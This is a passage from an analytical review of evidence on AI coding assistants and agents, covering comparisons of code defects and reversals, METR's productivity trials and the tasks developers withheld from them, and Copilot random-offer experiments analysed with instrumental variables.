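measured gap = true gap × (1 − AI share of the human group)

If 12% of the pull requests counted as human were undisclosed agent work, a true gap of 10 points would look like 8.8, and if 50% were, it would look like 5. As more developers use agents without saying so, AI and human work will look more alike in these records even if neither changes.

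### Reversals, defects and security flaws

Studies of what happens after merging find no consistent difference between AI and human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), the largest comparison of reversals across agents, followed AIDev pull requests for 90 days after merging. The reversal rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents were close to the human rate. The pooled rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, a third lower than people's, but it rises to 13.0% when Codex is excluded.

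The agent and human requests are less closely matched than they seem. The human requests come from 810 projects that agents also worked in, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent requests come from those projects. The reversal figures aren't limited to those 9,750, since they include 17,756 requests by Codex alone. Kraishan identified reversals from the messages on later commits to the file each request changed most, so if that file was edited often, the commit might have undone a different change.

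Khosravani and Mockus compared commits within the same projects and also got different results for different agents. Developers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, but in the comparison with OpenHands, an open-source agent, they reversed 1.38% of the agent's commits and 1.03% of human ones.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) matched the code itself most closely, in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They found AI-written code through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and paired it with human code of similar length from the same project, in the same language and from the same or a nearby folder. The human code predates the project's first known use of AI, which greatly reduces the risk of hidden AI help but means that the two groups date from different periods.

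CodeQL, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, raised 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of human code. Both had about 0.5 high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines. Roughly half of the alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, and without those the rates would be about 5.6 for AI code and 6.6 for human code. The AI code needed more changes over the following 30 and 90 days. The alert rates cover only matched code, so they don't show how much the matching changed the result.

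Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same project and period, and checked whether each request added settings likely to waste computing resources or make the system harder to maintain. They found that 10.4% of the agent requests and 10.3% of the human ones did. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio, 0.83 to 1.25, is consistent with a moderate difference in either direction.

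Baumann and colleagues report a much worse result for AI. When an agent wrote more than 99% of the code in a session, the committed code had about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. But they compared ways of working rather than matched pieces of code. Developers who leave everything to an agent may be building quick prototypes, where anyone's code would be less secure. They may also check the code less, which would be a real drawback of using agents this way.

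Review can bias most of these comparisons, because they include only code that someone decided to keep. If maintainers are stricter with agents, a low defect rate in the agent code they accept may reflect the reviewers' work as much as the agent's. Only the infrastructure pairs also include requests that projects hadn't merged. In the 2,039 pairs where both requests were merged, agents and people were again almost level, at 8.9% and 8.8%.

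*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses one company's records to compare pull requests by the same author in the same month. Within a week of an AI-labelled request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Faulty AI code could explain the extra bug fixes, but it shouldn't lead to more new features. After a further adjustment for how busy the authors were, the remaining difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The company's data didn't show which files each request changed, so some of the bug fixes may have been unrelated to the earlier code.

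## Trials of coding assistants and the tasks developers hold back

Random assignment decides which tasks may involve AI instead of leaving that choice to the developer. Hard tasks are therefore equally likely to fall in either group, as are tasks with any feature that nobody recorded. Trials of coding assistants mostly measure speed and output, not safety. They are still relevant to selective engagement because developers make choices before and after assignment, and in recent trials those choices have nearly invalidated the results.

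### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had already worked on these projects for an average of five years.

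Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the task could involve AI. On the 136 completed tasks that allowed it, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they could use no generative AI. The measure was:

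change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden − 1

Developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pieces, as they could if researchers counted pull requests.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. After the trial, developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

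By chance, the tasks on which AI was allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Without a correction for this, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025, used by experts on code they knew well. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and Becker and colleagues expected more reliable AI to speed up the same developers. They also acknowledged that the tasks weren't entirely typical, because they had asked for tasks of two hours or less and the list left out work such as reviewing other people's code. They couldn't tell which way this affected the result.

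### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but called them an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

| Change in time when AI was allowed | Estimate | Confidence interval |
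| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

More developers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One told METR (2026), "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand. Tasks were still assigned at random to be done with or without AI, but only if developers submitted them.

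If a developer holds back even one task that AI would speed up greatly, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand and 5% less with AI, and an eleventh that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Doing everything by hand takes 40 hours, and doing everything with AI takes 21, a saving of 47.5%. If the developer holds back the eleventh task, the trial measures a saving of 5%. METR's first trial averaged proportional changes across tasks instead of adding up hours. By that method, the saving on all eleven tasks would be about 23%, and it would also fall to 5% without the eleventh.

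METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most, which is somewhat doubtful because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them. But people can misjudge the average and still rank their tasks correctly, and a developer who expects to save 18 hours out of 20 is unlikely to be wrong that AI will save time. METR's inference seems right, but its figures can't show how large the bias is, because nobody knows what share of their tasks was withheld by the 30% to 50% of developers who held some back.

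An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. It estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole trial, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Adjusting for missing tasks and missing developers raises the overall estimate to about 20%, but the analyst deliberately chose values that favour a high speed-up and doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

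Some selection also happened after tasks were randomly assigned. Certain developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks would be quicker than average, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Time was also hard to measure, because developers who run several agents at once often work on something else while they wait. METR judged both problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

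Better tools probably explain part of the change in the table from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which likely made people less willing to work without AI, and the six original developers who are missing from the second trial may not resemble the ten who came back. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and bases this mainly on conversations with developers.

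METR planned several changes. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade people to submit all their tasks. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing tasks, but would make the experiment less realistic. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI on every task would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would deter even more people from joining and would detect effects less reliably. METR also planned to rely more on questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of agents working alone. It appears to have published no later trial comparing work with and without AI, and its *Notes*, a list of shorter research updates, include none up to 16 November 2026.

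### Offering the tool at random

Companies can run a trial without restricting how employees work by offering the tool to a random group and letting them decide whether to use it. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't gives the effect of making the tool available. Because many people ignore the offer, this effect is diluted, as it is in crash records of cars with driver assistance.

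If researchers know how far the offer raised use, they can undo the dilution:

effect on those the offer moved = effect of the offer ÷ rise in use

Suppose 10% of developers use an assistant without being offered it and 50% use it when offered, so the offer raises use by 40 percentage points. If the group with the offer completes 8% more work, the gain among those whose behaviour the offer changed is 8% ÷ 0.40, or 20%. Both groups include the 10% who would use the assistant anyway and the 50% who never would, so the difference must come from the remaining 40%. Statisticians call the random offer an *instrumental variable* and the result a *local average treatment effect*, local because it covers only that 40%.

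The division is valid only if the offer is made at random, raises use, does not put anyone off using a tool they would otherwise have used, and does not affect colleagues' work. The offer must also change output only by getting people to use the tool, which is the assumption most likely to fail in an office. Suppose the offer comes with a training session that makes everyone 2% more productive, whether or not they use the assistant. Then only 6 of the 8 points came from using it, and the true gain is 15%, but the formula still gives 20%.

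As with the little-used car systems, low take-up also magnifies every error in the result.

### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly completed lines of code as the developer typed. Microsoft and Accenture each gave a random group of developers access and made the others wait. A large, unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all its developers in random order over about six weeks.

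At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered the assistant signed up within two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April, because developers in the control group had heard about such tools and were asking for access. At Accenture, where the offer came with training and encouragement from managers, take-up levelled off at a little over 60%. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in use, because the estimates are most reliable then.

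The table compares the results of the random offers with those of a simpler method, which tracks how developers' output changed after they adopted Copilot, relative to developers who hadn't adopted it yet. The ranges are calculated here from the paper's standard errors.

| Increase in completed pull requests (95% range) | From the random offer | From who chose to adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft (1,746 developers) | 27% (2% to 53%) | 8% (3% to 13%) |
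| Accenture (320) | 18% (−19% to 55%) | 53% (34% to 71%) |
| Electronics manufacturer (3,054) | 54% (−30% to 138%) | 2% (−3% to 7%) |
| Combined | 26% (6% to 46%) | 6% (3% to 10%) |

The second method gives much narrower ranges, but its results depend on who adopted Copilot and when. Its estimate of Copilot's benefit is about three times the random-offer estimate at Accenture and less than a third of it at Microsoft. Selection may therefore have worked in opposite directions at the two companies, as Cui and colleagues also suggest. However, the two methods cover somewhat different people, and the ranges are wide enough that chance could account for part of the difference.

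The 26% estimate is uncertain. Microsoft accounts for 64% of its weight, and including an abandoned second experiment at Accenture, during which the company laid off 42% of the participants, would lower it to 21%. Accenture's training and encouragement could also have raised output directly, as the invented training session does. The outcome is a count of pull requests, a measure METR deliberately avoided. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to compile the code) that succeeded fell by 17%.

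The division makes a large difference for one of Microsoft's quality measures, the approval rate of pull requests. The offer of Copilot raised this rate by 3.8%. For developers who used Copilot because of the offer, the instrumental-variable estimate of the increase is 24% when every week counts equally, and 9.9% when weeks with a larger difference in use count for more. A reader who saw only one of these three figures could easily misjudge Copilot's effect.

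### What chance decides and what people still choose

| Design | Chance decides | People still choose | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's trials | Whether a listed task may involve AI | Whether to join, which tasks to list, and whether to use AI when allowed | Effect of permission on the listed tasks |
| Company offers | Who gets access, or gets it first | Whether to use the tool, and for what | Effect of availability and, after division, the effect on those the offer moved |

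Neither design measures the effect in every case. In the company experiments, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, so the experiments could not measure how it would have affected them. Developers who adopted it because it was offered may have had more or less to gain than the others. At Microsoft, for instance, 82% of recent hires adopted it, compared with 72% of long-serving staff.

A manager deciding whether to buy licences needs to know the effect of offering the tool. Cui and colleagues warn against forecasting this effect from early take-up, because use kept growing. By January 2024, 76% of the Microsoft developers who got the original offer had adopted Copilot, as had 64% of those who had to wait. As use approaches 100%, the effect of offering the tool becomes nearly the same as its effect where it is used.

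The division also works for METR's first trial, where the coin flip decided only whether developers were allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings METR checked, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks that allowed it, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 recordings of tasks that prohibited it. Permission therefore raised use by about 78 percentage points. Dividing the 19% slowdown from permission by 0.78 gives an estimated slowdown of about 24% on the tasks where permission led developers to use AI.

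### Recruiting a group without AI

In 2023, Microsoft was already struggling to keep a comparison group for a tool that completed lines of code. Keeping one is much harder now that AI writes much of the code at leading firms. According to Kwa (2026), Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A company working at that rate would lose a lot of output by putting even a few engineers back on manual coding.

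In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much keeping their AI tools for one month was worth to them, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR treats this as weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and some people gave more than their whole estimated salary. It suggests repeating the survey with real stakes, by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. That would produce more honest answers and a small group working without AI.

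A group working without AI would still be an odd benchmark. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who have lost the habit of manual coding may be slower than they were in 2022, so a trial today would measure their lack of practice along with the AI's help. This hardly matters to a firm that will never go back to manual coding, because it is choosing between one model and another. But anyone who wants to know how much AI has sped up software development, or AI research itself, needs an estimate of what people would have done without it.

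METR's recruits objected to doing half their work without AI, so it might help to randomly assign only a tenth of tasks to the no-AI group. An even split of 800 tasks puts 400 in that group. A trial that assigned a tenth would need about 2,200 tasks for the same precision, but developers would do only about 220 of them without AI. Developers could also record every task they hold back, with their forecasts for it. Researchers would then at least know how much was missing, and could offer extra pay to bring a random sample of those tasks into the trial.

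### Doing without one

METR's newest design still uses random assignment but has no group working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, gave each participant eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back a task, because there was only one. But METR chose that task, and the ratio between the models could be quite different on another. The pilot also doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

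Researchers can also compare people who use the tools with people who haven't adopted them yet. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that took up coding assistants and agents at different times. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched developers within a group of more than 100,000 and found that cumulative effects on commits rose from 40% with autocomplete to 180% with autonomous agents. Both studies found that much of the gain disappears before it reaches finished software, and Chen and Stratton attribute part of the loss from agents to slower code review. Both samples are far larger than any trial's. However, firms and developers choose when to adopt, so if someone starts using an agent at the beginning of a busy project, the agent will appear to have caused the extra work. Accenture's 53% and 18% show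 how much a comparison of this kind can differ from a random offer, even in the same company.

Another substitute is to have an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. Amy Deng at METR (2026) did this for 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person. Deng treats them as a soft upper bound, partly because of selective engagement: people turn to AI where they expect it to help. If someone spends four hours on tasks that AI makes four times as fast and four hours in meetings, their overall speed-up is 2.5 times. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In one small check, such work made up 47% of the estimated manual time. Epoch AI applied a similar method to changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It found that on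 a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of manual work. Counting only merged changes leaves out any time contributors lost on failed attempts.

Surveys are cheaper than trials and cover work of every kind. The 349 workers in METR's survey reported a median threefold increase in their speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may be more realistic, or the result of that one trial may have made them too pessimistic.

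Estimating productivity from output figures requires strong assumptions. Kwa argues that an eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, so the estimate would be too high if agents write longer code for the same job. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

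METR has also tried to infer the effect from how quickly AI itself is improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined internal data and interviewed staff, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks) and, tentatively, that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR measured the faster pace against Anthropic's own past. The 80% estimate is harder to check because it depends on how fast the same researchers would have progressed in 2026 without AI, and none of them worked without it.
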